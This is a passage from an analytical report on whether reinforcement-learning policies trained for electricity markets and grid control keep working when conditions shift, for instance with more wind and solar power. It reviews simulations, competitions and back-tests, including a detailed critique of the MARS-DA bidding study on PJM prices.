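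A back-test, which assumes the original prices don't change, would have predicted a combined gain of about €1,355 a day, but the simulation showed a loss of about €1,498. The households that did nothing benefited, each gaining €0.57 a day when 600 households were on the schedule.

In financial markets, similar policies can deepen a crash within minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three large language models (LLMs) how they would trade in various market situations and built simulated traders that acted on the answers. Without these traders, a large wave of selling lowered the price by 9.2%. One model, DeepSeek, often sold after a sharp fall if it was already losing money. The price fell by 13.8% with 200 traders based on DeepSeek, by 17.3% with 400 and by 23.7% with 800. Traders based on another model, Luna, did not react to price changes alone and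 left the fall at 9.2%. The number of similar agents therefore matters only if their shared rule adds to the price movement.

The size of the crash also depends on how such agents stop trading. When the simulated traders had to sell everything after a 3% loss, the first sales pushed others past the same limit, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. A rule that made losing traders stop trading without selling kept the crash to 9.2%. A battery can stop this way too, because it places no orders while idle.

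### When a fixed policy does not fail badly

Sometimes a change does not alter the best action. If the night and midday prices both fall by €20, to €10 and €40, the old cycle earns 0.9 × 40 − 10 = €26 a day. That is €2 more than before, because the energy lost in the battery costs less.

A small change may reduce profit without causing any drawdown. If only the midday price falls, from €60 to €40, the cycle still earns €6 a day. The owner loses three-quarters of the income, but the accumulated profit keeps rising. Similarly, one policy in *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that used only absolute prices and the calendar captured 78.9% of the best possible profit on Belgian prices from 2010 and 2011. It captured only 28.8% on those from 2012 to 2025, but still made money overall.

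Losses also stay small if the policy has learned to do nothing when margins are thin. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, tested a fixed policy on New York prices from April to June 2020, when the average gap between high and low prices within 24 hours was only 27.8% of its training level. The policy earned an average of $18.04 per two-week period by almost ceasing to trade, moving only about 2 MWh with a battery that could store 10 MWh. A controller that planned ahead using the same price forecasts but ignored battery wear moved 77 MWh and lost $685.51. The training reward had included a charge of $10 per MWh for wear, which gave the policy an incentive to stay idle. Its training data also contained some artificial price shocks, which may have helped.

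A firm limit can cap the damage from a single extreme day. The lowest price in the Belgian data was −€500 per MWh. If the battery in the example bought at €50 and sold at that price, it would lose €500 in one day, more than in 15 ordinary bad days. A rule against selling below zero would limit the loss to the €50 already spent.

A policy's success after one change is weak evidence that it will survive the next. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) changed different parts of a simple simulated environment and found that the ranking of three RL algorithms depended on which part had changed. The battery policy would pass a test in which all prices fell by €20 but would still lose €32 a day when midday prices fell below night prices.

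## Simulations that raise the share of renewables

Whether a fixed policy still works after a change depends on the change, so the most direct evidence about renewables comes from simulations in which researchers alter the amount of wind or solar power and then test the agents. The results are mixed and hard to interpret, mainly because more wind can make a task harder for every policy, regardless of its training data.

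### A gas plant with and without wind

SustainGym, the set of test environments by Yeh and colleagues, includes a simulated gas power station modelled on a real plant in the United States. It has three gas turbines and one steam turbine, which together can produce about 593 MW. Every 15 minutes, the agent sets 15 controls, including each unit's output, to meet local demand for electricity and steam. Its negative reward penalises the fuel burned, every change in a unit's output, and any failure to meet demand or stay within operating limits. Each megawatt of unmet electricity demand carries a penalty of 1,000, and the penalties for unmet steam demand and breached operating limits are similar.

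In this simulation, wind affects the plant only by reducing the demand it must meet. The researchers converted simulated wind speeds into the output of a wind fleet with a maximum of 300 MW, about half the plant's own capacity, and the plant had to supply the remaining demand. Because wind output rises and falls, the plant's turbines must change their output more often, and each change has a cost.

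Some agents trained without wind and others with 300 MW of it, all using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of RL. They then all ran the plant with 300 MW of wind, on data from 250 days between May 2021 and January 2022. In one version a single agent controlled the whole plant, and in another each of the four units had its own agent. In both versions, the agents trained without wind did better.

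Yeh and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that the greater variability made the windy environment harder to learn in, but they did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is the reward formula, which includes a heavy penalty for a shortfall but none for surplus electricity beyond the cost of the fuel. An agent used to the higher demand of a windless grid may tend to produce slightly too much when the wind blows, which reduces its reward less than producing too little would.

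The change was also mild in that much of what the agents had learned remained correct, because they observed current demand and a forecast of it, and the turbines worked exactly as before. The reward did not include electricity prices, so more wind could not turn a profitable action into a losing one, as happened with the battery that kept selling at midday.

### Why the retrained agent is the right comparison

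Suppose a plant costs €100,000 a day to run under a fixed policy, and the cost rises to €130,000 once a wind farm opens nearby. If an agent trained with the wind farm can run the plant for €125,000 a day, then only €5,000 of the €30,000 increase comes from the outdated training, and retraining could save that amount. The other €25,000 comes from the harder task.

The retrained agent thus stands in for the best policy under the new conditions, and the gap between the two agents is an estimate of regret. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the retraining worked. For the gas plant, the estimate was negative. True regret cannot be negative, so the retrained agents cannot have been close to the best possible policy. The fixed policy did no worse than the one the same algorithm learned from the new data, but both may have performed badly. The only other benchmark for the gas plant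 was an agent that acted at random. The researchers also kept only the model that performed best in training out of several runs, so the comparison rests on very few trained agents.

The same method gave different answers in the suite's other simulations:

| Simulation | Original training | Test conditions | Agents trained on the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | No wind | 300 MW of wind | Did worse |
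| Data centre | Grid emissions of May 2019 | Grid emissions of May 2021 | Did about the same |
| Electric-car charging | Summer 2019 | Summer 2021 | Did slightly better in general |
| Building temperature | Summer 2004 | Winter 2003 | Did much better |

The building simulation is the closest parallel to the battery example, because a policy that has learned to cool rooms in summer often has to heat them in winter. Yeh and colleagues report no comparison of this kind for the suite's battery simulation. That simulation could not have shown the effect of more wind or solar power anyway, because all 33 generators in its market are conventional thermal plants.

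### The 2020 power network competition

The French grid operator RTE and several partners have held a series of competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated power network running. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 edition, which included a track testing how agents adapt to a changing energy mix.

Each test scenario lasted a simulated week, in five-minute steps, but ended early if any consumer lost supply. If a line carries too much power for too long, it disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may then fail too. An agent can prevent this cheaply by changing how lines connect at substations, or more expensively by changing the output of power plants. Agents had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from.

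Participants trained their agents on five energy mixes with renewable shares from 10% to 30%. The 24 test scenarios used mixes unknown to the participants, with shares of 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. Only the 32% mix was outside the training range, by two percentage points. A later survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the track as a rise in the share from 10% to 30%, but the agents had trained on that whole range.

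An agent scored 0 if it did no better than an agent that never acted, and 80 if it completed the week. It could earn up to 20 more by cutting operating costs, but no agent did. The winning agent, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, averaged 51.06.

At least one agent completed each scenario with a renewable share of 17% or 22%. The seven scenarios that no agent completed all had shares of 27% or 32%. The agents may have failed there because the conditions were unfamiliar, or because a grid with more wind and solar power is harder to run, since large amounts of power can arrive at once in places where the lines are weak. An agent trained only on 32% mixes might have failed too.

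The table shows two invented cases in which an agent trained on shares of up to 30% gets identical scores for different reasons.

| Cause of the failures | Trained up to 30%, tested at 20% | Trained up to 30%, tested at 32% | Trained at 32%, tested at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | 60 | 30 | 58 |
| Harder conditions | 60 | 30 | 31 |

Distinguishing the two causes requires agents of the kind in the last column, and the competition had none. A test below the training range, at 5% for example, would also have helped, because those conditions would have been unfamiliar but probably not harder.

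Some details of the results point towards difficulty as the explanation. Marot and colleagues judged three of the seven scenarios, two at 27% and one at 32%, to be infeasible because many lines were already overloaded at the start. Excluding these leaves no named failures within the training range. They describe the other unfinished scenarios at 32% as tough but possible. In all of these, the network struggled to carry a surge of renewable power away from one substation. The remaining failures fit both explanations, since 32% was both the only unfamiliar share and the highest.

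The runner-up, with 49.32 points, was an expert system rather than an RL agent. It went through an ordered list of 200 switching actions and simulated their effects before choosing one. It failed in the same seven scenarios, which is hard to explain by outdated training alone, although its designers may have used the training scenarios to choose the 200 actions. All of the top ten entries, including the RL agents, simulated actions before taking them, and this check reflects the current state of the network. The competition therefore provides little evidence of how a learned policy would perform without this check.

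Failures can cluster in familiar conditions, as they did in the competition's other track, where a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. There were nine scenarios that no agent completed, and almost all of them took place in winter, when consumption is high. Winters were familiar because the agents had hundreds of simulated years to train on.

Results from that track also allow a rough version of the missing comparison, for attacks on lines instead of renewables. Baidu's agent from an earlier competition in 2020, which had no opponent, scored 58.21 without attacks and 19.10 with them, a fall of 39 points. Its later agent, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71.21 and 61.05, a fall of 10. If the 10 points reflect the extra difficulty of the attacks, the remaining 29 reflect the lack of practice against them. The split is approximate because the two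 agents also differed in other ways.

### Later competitions and benchmarks

The 2022 edition of the competition used a much more ambitious energy mix, in which fossil fuels supplied less than 3% of electricity. But it did not test adaptation, because participants received 32 years of training scenarios with the new mix already in place, as Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*. A team called Maze-RL won, according to L2RPN Baselines' *External Contributions*, a page that lists past entries.

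The organisers' example agent scored 26.80 on the test scenarios, on a scale where doing nothing earns 0. It combined simple rules with a policy trained by PPO, and could limit renewable output and use seven batteries. Its score is not comparable with the 2020 scores, because the network, the available actions and the scoring had all changed. The result still shows that an agent can learn something useful about running a nearly carbon-free grid if its training data represent such a grid.

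In preliminary experiments, Serré and colleagues found that training on all the available scenarios gave worse results than training on selected ones, so they used only the most difficult week of the year, in February. As with the gas plant, the training data that best matched the test did not produce the best agent. Easier conditions worked better for the gas plant and harder ones worked better here, so neither result supports a general rule about what to train on.

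A newer benchmark, *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests a small decrease in wind power rather than an increase. It simulates five generating companies that bid against each other in a wholesale market. Under normal conditions, the companies' learned policies earned a combined £395,000 a day, compared with £6,900 for bidding at cost, £303,000 for a fixed medium mark-up and £598,000 for the highest allowed mark-up. Reducing wind output by 5% did not change the ranking of the four strategies, but such a small change is weak evidence about a market that has doubled its wind capacity.

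The same benchmark also tests a simulated transmission operator under harsher conditions. An agent trained only to reduce costs overloaded lines at a rate of 36% in normal conditions. The rate rose to 49% when the lines could carry 15% less power, and to 41% when demand was 15% higher. These conditions would make overloads more likely under any policy, and the test included no agent that had trained in them. The increases therefore combine the effects of harder conditions and unfamiliar ones, as the competition results do.

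### Predicting frequency problems in Yunnan

A study of the grid in China's Yunnan province comes closer to separating the two. Its models only make predictions and take no actions. A power grid must keep its frequency close to a fixed value. If a large plant fails, the frequency drops, and the inertia of the heavy rotating parts in conventional generators slows the fall. Wind and solar plants connect through electronics and provide little inertia, so the same fault becomes more dangerous as their share grows. In South Australia in 2016, storms disconnected much of the renewable generation, and the drop in frequency left 1.7 million people without power.

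*Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of predicting whether a fault would push the frequency beyond safe limits. The first was a neural network trained on simulated faults. The second was a simplified physical model, which calculates the response from the grid's current inertia and control settings. The third was a neural network that first learned from the physical model, over a wide range of settings, and then from the simulated faults.

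For this test, the researchers trained the networks on cases with renewable shares of 45% and 55% and tested them at 40%, 50% and 60%. The plain neural network's accuracy fell from 97% at the training shares to 94% at the new ones. The physical model stayed at 93% and the combined model at 98%.

The physical model was not trained on cases at any particular share of renewables, so its accuracy is a rough guide to how difficult the new cases were. That accuracy did not change, so the new cases were probably not much harder, and the neural network more likely became less accurate because they were unfamiliar. This inference could be wrong, because cases that are easy for one model can be hard for another.

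Zhang and colleagues call the network's decline in performance catastrophic. Its error rate doubled, from 3% to 6%, but it was still slightly more accurate than the physical model. The new shares were also all within five percentage points of one used in training, and 50% lay between the two training shares. The researchers cite earlier work that reported a decline of about 10% for shares that differed significantly from the training data.

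A policy could do worse than one would expect from these figures, because its mistakes can compound, or better, because a wrong prediction may still lead to the best action. The harm also depends on the type of error, since a missed danger could end in a blackout, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary precaution.

### Changes in level and changes in who takes part

The share of renewables can rise because existing solar panels produce more or because new owners join the market. Innocenti Uccini, Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *Learning to Clear Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets*, tested both changes on a learned method for settling trades. In their simulated markets, ten participants produce and use energy and trade directly with each other. Clearing such a market means finding a set of trades that no participant would want to change, given what the others do.

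A standard algorithm does this in rounds. In each round, every participant revises its plan and exchanges messages with its trading partners, and the process often takes more than a thousand rounds. The researchers trained a neural network to add a correction in each round so that the process ends sooner. The training markets differed from each other by up to 10% in their levels of demand, flexible generation and renewable output. The researchers then tested the network, without further training, on markets that differed by up to 40%, or had one participant more or fewer.

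The table gives the median number of rounds for a market with few trading links and one with many.

| Trading links | Test markets | Standard algorithm | With learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Similar to training | 1,419 | 238 |
| Few | Levels up to 40% different | 1,660 | 324 |
| Few | One participant more or fewer | 1,634 | 299 |
| Many | Similar to training | 2,466 | 610 |
| Many | Levels up to 40% different | 2,368 | 680 |
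| Many | One participant more or fewer | 1,028 | 786 |

In the market with many links, the correction reduced the median by 75% in familiar conditions, by 71% when levels changed, and by only 24% when a participant joined or left. In some dense markets, it slowed the process. In the market with the fewest links, the type of change made hardly any difference.

Innocenti Uccini and colleagues point out that the learned method lost part of its advantage because the markets with a changed set of participants were easier for the standard algorithm, which left less time to save. In the densely linked example, the standard algorithm needed 1,438 fewer rounds than before, while the learned method needed only 176 more. Judging by the gap alone would greatly exaggerate how much the change harmed the learned method.

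The correction shrinks in every round until effectively only the standard algorithm remains, and the researchers prove that the process always reaches a valid result. Poorly matched training data can therefore slow the process but cannot produce a wrong set of trades, a guarantee that a battery policy lacks. The changes in level also went both up and down and affected demand as well as renewables, so they do not represent a steady rise in the renewable share.

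### What simulation can and cannot show

In a simulation, researchers can train one agent with more wind and another without it, then test both on the same days. Nobody can do this with a real grid, where the weather, fuel prices and demand change along with the renewable share. Researchers can also study shares that no grid has reached yet, and let an agent cause hundreds of blackouts without harming anyone. For small problems, they can calculate the best possible result, as Yeh and colleagues did for car charging, and see how close retraining comes to it.

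A simulation cannot show how likely the future it simulates is. A developer can simulate the battery owner's future with high evening prices and with low ones, but the results will not show which to expect. The 32% mix in the 2020 competition was likewise simulated on one possible grid. With different lines or a battery near the overloaded substation, the same share of renewables might have caused no trouble.

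Simulations also tend to hold other people's behaviour fixed. In SustainGym's electricity market, every generator always bids its true cost. Leaving out how people react, for example by building batteries in California, can make a policy look safer than it is, or worse than it is if those reactions would have softened the change.

The scores are also difficult to translate into financial losses, because the competitions measured how long a network survived and the Yunnan study measured correct predictions. Neither gives a drawdown. Only one of these studies, by Pan and colleagues, had learned policies bid for profit in a market with wind power, and they warn that good results on PowerZooJax do not guarantee safe operation of a real power system. None of the studies trained a policy to earn money in a market and then raised the renewable share far enough to change the daily pattern of prices.

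## A back-test of electricity bidding in the PJM market

Unlike those simulations, a back-test scores a trading policy in money, at prices that actually occurred. In *MARS-DA*, Chen and colleagues trained bidding policies for a gas power plant on data from 2018 to 2021, then tested them on 2022 and on September 2024 to September 2025. The prices come from PJM, which runs the power grid and wholesale market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. In the later period, the maximum drawdown was 8.12% for their own system and 55% to 62% for the four methods they compared it with. They describe this period as a test of recent structural changes, such as a higher renewable share, and conclude that single policies suffer catastrophic losses when regimes shift. But the study gives little evidence that a regime shift caused the large gap in drawdown.

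### How the simulated plant earns money

The plant can produce 100 MW, and its fuel cost follows the daily price of natural gas. For each hour, a policy chooses the share α of the output to sell in the day-ahead market. The rest goes to the real-time market, where the price is still unknown when the day-ahead offers go in. The hour's profit is the revenue from both markets, minus fuel, start-up costs and penalties for breaking the plant's technical limits.

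Suppose fuel costs $35 per MWh and the day-ahead price is $45. Selling everything day-ahead earns 100 × (45 − 35) = $1,000. Selling everything in real time loses $500 if the real-time price is $30 and earns $5,500 if it is $90.

Leaving out start-up costs and penalties, the profit formula can be rearranged as

100 × (real-time price − fuel cost) + 100α × (day-ahead price − real-time price)

The policy controls only the second part. Under these formulas, the plant sells 100 MW in every hour, even when both prices are below its fuel cost and a real owner might shut it down. One policy can therefore earn more than another only from the gap between the two prices, which is close to zero on average. In 2024, PJM's day-ahead price averaged $31.41 per MWh and its real-time price $31.32, according to the *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025) by Monitoring Analytics, the company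 that monitors competition in the market. At those averages, always selling in one market instead of the other would have changed the plant's profit for the year by only about $79,000. To gain more than that, a policy has to predict which hours will have a higher real-time price.

The policies' inputs include the day-ahead price, its volatility over the past 24 hours, a demand forecast, the state of the plant and the time, but not wind or solar output. The day-ahead price is a questionable input because real owners submit their offers before the auction sets it. If the policies received the price for the hour they were bidding on, they had information that no real bidder has.

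### Two agents and a gate

MARS-DA consists of three policies, all trained with PPO. The safe agent learns to sell day-ahead. If π is the hour's profit, its reward is

π × α − λ × |π| × (1 − α)

where λ sets how heavily it pays for straying into the real-time market. With λ = 1, an hour that earns $1,000 with 80% sold day-ahead gives a reward of 800 − 200 = 600. The speculating agent's formula swaps α and 1 − α, so the same hour gives it −600, and it learns to hold output back for the real-time market. These rewards keep each agent in its role even in hours when the other market pays better.

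Chen and colleagues then freeze both agents and train the gate, which they call the Meta-Controller. Each hour it gives the two agents weights that add up to 1, and the plant follows the weighted average of their proposals. If the safe agent proposes selling 95 MW day-ahead and has a weight of 0.7, and the speculating agent proposes 10 MW and has a weight of 0.3, the plant sells 69.5 MW. At the prices in the example, it would earn $542.50 if the real-time price were $30 and $2,372.50 if it were $90.

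The gate also stops learning before the tests, so MARS-DA as a whole is a fixed policy. A single policy could choose any split that MARS-DA can. The study therefore compares fixed policies that differ in how they were built and trained.

### The results

Three of the four baselines are single learned policies. One is plain PPO, and another uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL method that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The third, CVaR-PPO, optimises the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases. The fourth baseline, RollingOpt, learns nothing from the training period. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which optimises each decision over a forecast of the next hours and then repeats the process. Its forecast is a moving average of the previous 24 hours.

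Every figure is an average over ten runs. The Sortino ratio resembles the Sharpe ratio but divides by the variability of poor returns only. These are the results for 2022:

| Method | Profit | Sharpe ratio | Sortino ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-DA | $60.1 million | 0.978 | 3.142 | 2.84% |
| CVaR-PPO | $61.5 million | 0.697 | 3.126 | 3.99% |
| RollingOpt | $60.7 million | 0.646 | 3.520 | 36.78% |
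| SAC | $62.4 million | 0.424 | 3.226 | 3.15% |
| PPO | $67.6 million | 0.545 | 3.590 | 6.77% |

And these are the results for September 2024 to September 2025:

| Method | Profit | Sharpe ratio | Sortino ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-DA | $4.45 million | 0.270 | 1.808 | 8.12% |
| CVaR-PPO | $2.86 million | 0.248 | 1.150 | 55.91% |
| RollingOpt | $1.15 million | 0.145 | 0.478 | 61.63% |
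| SAC | $1.70 million | 0.126 | 0.713 | 55.48% |
| PPO | $1.46 million | 0.183 | 0.601 | 60.18% |

### Did the single policies fail because they were outdated?

The first test was already severe. PJM's average price in 2022 was $80.14 per MWh, the highest since its markets began in 1999, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2022 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2023). No training year had averaged more than $39.78. Yet the three single learned policies had drawdowns of only 3% to 7%, and all earned more than MARS-DA. A single policy can evidently perform well despite a large change, at least when the change makes its plant more profitable.

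Every baseline ended the later period with a profit, although Chen and colleagues write that MARS-DA was "the only agent to avoid catastrophic losses". Profits were so much lower than in 2022 that small losses could produce large percentages.

CVaR-PPO, for example, earned an average of about $7,200 a day in the later period. At that rate, it would have accumulated about $51,000 after one week, and a $28,000 loss at that point would have been a drawdown of 55%, but only 1% of the profit for the whole period. In 2022, when the method earned about $168,000 a day, the same loss after one week would have been a drawdown of 2.4%. It would also have been smaller than the temporary losses of more than $30,000 to $50,000 that Chen and colleagues mention for that year. They do not report dollar losses for the later period or the dates of the drawdowns.

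The small base is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the methods. MARS-DA earned only 1.6 times as much as CVaR-PPO, but its drawdown was one-seventh as deep. Unless their worst stretches came at very different times, MARS-DA probably avoided some losses.

The gap in Sharpe ratios is smaller, with 0.270 for MARS-DA and 0.248 for CVaR-PPO. MARS-DA's ratio fell by 72% from its 2022 level, slightly more than the 64% to 70% declines of the single learned policies. All ten runs used the same 13 months of prices, so they do not establish whether such small differences would recur.

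RollingOpt is the strongest evidence that outdated training was not to blame. It had no training period and used the latest prices for its forecasts every day, yet it had the deepest drawdown of all. It also did poorly in 2022, with a drawdown of 37%. Its forecast was a 24-hour average, which cannot show that prices will be higher in the evening than at night.

RollingOpt's drawdown grew by 25 percentage points between the two tests, while those of the single learned policies grew by 52 or 53. The extra 27 or so points may reflect outdated training, as the original explanation holds, but subtracting these drawdowns means little because they are measured against such different profits. As with the simulated gas plant in SustainGym, the direct way to find out is to train an agent on the new conditions and compare it with the old one. Chen and colleagues did not run this comparison.

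### Why profits fell so far

At full output, the plant would have produced 876,000 MWh in 2022, so MARS-DA's profit of $60.1 million is about $69 per MWh. The average market price was $80.14 per MWh, which leaves about $11 for fuel, implausibly little for that year. In Monitoring Analytics' breakdown of the average price, the rise in fuel and related costs since 2021 alone added $22.82 per MWh. Combined with the 2021 figures in Bowring (2022), *2021 State of the Market Report for PJM*, this puts the fuel component at about $49 per MWh in 2022.

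In the later period, MARS-DA's profit was less than $5 per MWh, a fall of 93%. The official figures show a much milder decline. The average price minus its fuel component was about $31 in 2022, $14 in 2024 and $21 in 2025. This comparison is rough, because the fuel component describes the whole market rather than any one plant's fuel bill. But Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) also estimates that a new, efficient gas plant's net revenue from selling energy rose by 20% between 2024 and 2025.

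The simulated plant may be at a point on the grid with unusual prices, or the simulation may miscalculate its fuel cost. Either way, the tiny profits that inflated the later drawdowns have no obvious connection with renewables. No policy could have raised them much, because the difference between the real-time price and the fuel cost is the part of the profit formula that α does not affect.

### What changed in PJM

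Wind and solar's combined share of PJM's generation rose from 4.2% in 2021, the last training year, to 6.5% in 2025. Wind supplied 3.3% in both 2020 and 2021, while solar supplied 0.5% and then 0.9%, according to Bowring. Wind supplied 3.7% in both 2024 and 2025, while solar rose from 2.1% to 2.8%, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). In Germany, renewables supplied more than half of all electricity in 2025.

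The table shows this rise alongside the changes in price and demand. Its second column covers everything except natural gas, coal and nuclear power, so it also includes hydropower, oil and waste. Prices are real-time averages that give more weight to hours with high demand, and their standard deviation measures volatility.

| Year | Other sources | Average price per MWh | Standard deviation | Average demand |
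|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.6% | $38.24 | $32.89 | 90.3 GW |
| 2019 | 6.4% | $27.32 | $23.12 | 88.1 GW |
| 2020 | 6.9% | $21.77 | $12.50 | 84.6 GW |
| 2021 | 7.4% | $39.78 | $27.72 | 87.6 GW |
| 2022 | 7.9% | $80.14 | $135.55 | 88.9 GW |
| 2023 | 7.9% | $31.08 | $19.77 | 86.2 GW |
| 2024 | 8.9% | $33.74 | $27.54 | 89.3 GW |
| 2025 | 9.6% | $50.73 | $58.74 | 92.6 GW |

Solar output more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base. Panels produce only by day, so solar's annual share understates its effect at noon. But even if all of the 2025 output had fallen within eight hours a day, it would have averaged about 8.5 GW in those hours, less than a tenth of average demand.

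Gas had a much larger effect on prices. Its contribution to the average price rose from $13.41 per MWh in 2024 to $22.21 in 2025, and Monitoring Analytics attributes 58.5% of the 2025 price increase to fuel and related costs. Demand set records in both winter and summer, partly because of data centres, and coal plants produced 19% more than in 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, which make up most of the later test, solar output rose by 46% and coal output by 16%, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Price Surge Raises Big Questions About Market Competitiveness in 2025*. If the policies suffered from unfamiliar conditions, expensive gas and high demand are at least as likely to be the cause as the two-percentage-point rise in the share of wind and solar.

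Chen and colleagues also describe the later period as significantly more volatile than 2022, but the standard deviation of official real-time prices in 2022 was more than twice that of 2025 and almost five times that of 2024. A winter storm in December 2022 contributed to that year's high volatility. Day-ahead prices support the claim slightly more, because their standard deviation was 55% of the average price in 2022 and 64% in 2024.

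### The tests of MARS-DA's parts

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of MARS-DA matter by removing or replacing them one at a time, a procedure called ablation. They ran these tests only on 2022 data, so the tests cannot explain the results from the later period.

| Version | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.978 | 2.84% |
| "Homogeneous" agents | 0.424 | 3.15% |
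| Fixed weights of one half each | 0.458 | 3.69% |
| Third, neutral agent added | 0.601 | 4.04% |
| Best single policy (CVaR-PPO) | 0.697 | 3.99% |

The second row is supposed to represent a group of similar agents, but its scores are those of the single SAC agent in the main results. It therefore doesn't support the claim Chen and colleagues base on it, that specialisation matters more than averaging over several agents. They also never report how the safe agent performs alone. If its drawdown matched the full system's, the gate would be unnecessary for limiting losses.

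The neutral agent learned to split output roughly evenly between the two markets. The gate could already produce such a split by giving the safe and speculating agents similar weights, so the third agent added almost nothing to what the plant could do. The Sharpe ratio still fell from 0.978 to 0.601. Chen and colleagues reasonably attribute the drop to the greater difficulty of training a gate for three agents. But if adding a nearly redundant agent can lower the ratio that much, some of the differences between MARS-DA and the baselines may also come from how well each training run went.

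The paper gives two different sets of results for the full system in 2022. Its tables show earnings of $60.1 million, a Sharpe ratio of 0.978 and a drawdown of 2.84%, while its text on fixed weights gives $64.3 million, 0.920 and 0.90% for the same measures. Using fixed weights earned $77.5 million, more than either figure for the full system.

Chen and colleagues describe the gate as an automatic "circuit breaker" that moves weight to the safe agent when prices become volatile. But they report a correlation of −0.075 between volatility and the speculating agent's weight, so a linear relation with volatility would account for about 0.6% of the variation in that weight. They also say the gate's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its weights, confirms that it switched between the agents. The entropy was 0.517. If they used natural logarithms, a gate that always used weights of about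 0.79 and 0.21 would have the same entropy.

### The gate's reward

The formula that Chen and colleagues print for the gate's reward would teach it to avoid profit. With their settings, the reward for an hourly profit of π dollars is

π/1000 − 2.5 × (π/100)²

The derivative of the reward is 1/1000 − π/2000, which is zero at π = 2, so the reward peaks at a profit of $2 per hour for a plant that can sell 100 MWh per hour.

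| Hourly profit | Reward |
|---|---|
| −$1,000 | −251 |
| $0 | 0 |
| $2 | 0.001 |
| $4 | 0 |
| $1,000 | −249 |

This formula scores a profit of $1,000 almost as badly as a loss of $1,000. Chen and colleagues intend the squared term to approximate the variance of returns, but it penalises the size of a profit even when profit is constant. A plant that earned exactly $1,000 every hour would have a variance of zero and a reward of −249 each hour.

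The formula may contain a misprint. If the two scaling factors, 1000 and 100, were swapped, the reward would peak at $2,000 an hour, or $20 per MWh, which is a more sensible target.

If the printed version is correct, the gate learned to make both profits and losses small. That would fit the results for 2022, when MARS-DA earned less than every baseline and less than its own two agents did with fixed weights. It might also fit the later period, because more hours end in a loss when margins are thin, and a policy that shrinks losses could then finish with a higher total and a shallower drawdown. The reward would then explain the better results in that period, and a single policy trained on the same reward might do just as well, but the study did not test one.

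### A decisive rerun

A new experiment could keep the plant and the test periods but would need a corrected reward, a checked fuel cost and inputs available to a real bidder. It should report losses in dollars, state the starting capital and begin on several different dates, so that one bad week at the start cannot determine the result. It should also test the simplest rules, such as always selling day-ahead. If that rule had a drawdown of about 8% in 2024–25, MARS-DA's low drawdown would need no further explanation.

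To measure how much outdated training hurts performance, the researchers could train a second PPO policy on every other month from September 2024 and compare it with the original on the months in between. The new policy would have only about 5,000 hours to learn from, against about 35,000 for the original. A third policy, trained on an equally small sample from 2018 to 2021, would show how much the smaller sample matters. If the policy trained on recent months also had a drawdown of 60%, market conditions would be the cause. If its drawdown were 10% and the third policy's were 60%, the drawdown would likely be due to outdated training.

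Even that result would not show that renewables were the cause, because gas prices and demand changed too. A model of PJM's merit order could isolate the effect of renewables by producing two sets of prices for 2024–25 with the same fuel costs, demand and weather, one using the wind and solar capacity of 2021 and the other using the actual capacity. The policy's loss on each set would be measured against a policy trained on prices of that kind, and any extra loss on the second set would come from the policy's unfamiliarity with the added wind and solar power. In PJM, that extra loss would probably be small, because the share of wind and solar rose so little. The same experiment would be more informative in a market where solar power has already changed which hours are cheap.

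## Back-tests on later years and other markets

The policies in the PJM back-test differed in both design and reward, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A back-test on Belgian prices varied only the inputs. In *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet used the same algorithm, reward and training prices to train seven versions of an agent to run HydroDam, a simulated pumped-storage plant. On later prices, the worst version captured 10% of the available profit and the best captured 56%.

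### A pumped-storage plant in Belgium

The plant pumps water into an upper reservoir when power is cheap and releases it through a turbine when power is expensive. A full reservoir stores about 8 MWh and takes five to six hours to fill. Every hour, the agent chooses to pump at full rate, release at full rate or wait. The plant recovers only 72% of the energy it uses for pumping, so a trade pays only if the selling price is at least 1.39 times the buying price.

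The agents learned from Belgian day-ahead prices from 2007 to 2009, using a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The researchers kept the version saved during training that did best on prices from 2010 and 2011. They then ran these fixed policies on Belgian prices from 2012 to 2025 and on 39 other European price zones. Each score is the policy's profit as a percentage of what an operator who knew all future prices would have earned.

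The researchers also tested a simple rule based on prices in the previous 34 hours. The rule is to pump when the current price is at or below the 16th percentile of those prices and to release when it is at or above the 68th. They chose these three numbers using the training data.

| Inputs | Training, 2007–09 | Validation, 2010–11 | Test, 2012–25 | Median of 39 other zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
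| Simple rule | 50.9% | 49.7% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| Absolute | 75.3% | 78.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |
| Relative | 41.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Forecast | 65.2% | 54.9% | 33.4% | 26.8% |
| Absolute and relative | 86.8% | 81.5% | 49.9% | 39.8% |
| Absolute and forecast | 88.1% | 84.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| Relative and forecast | 70.5% | 63.5% | 42.1% | 33.3% |
| All three | 89.4% | 85.3% | 55.6% | 47.5% |

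### Why some inputs carry over

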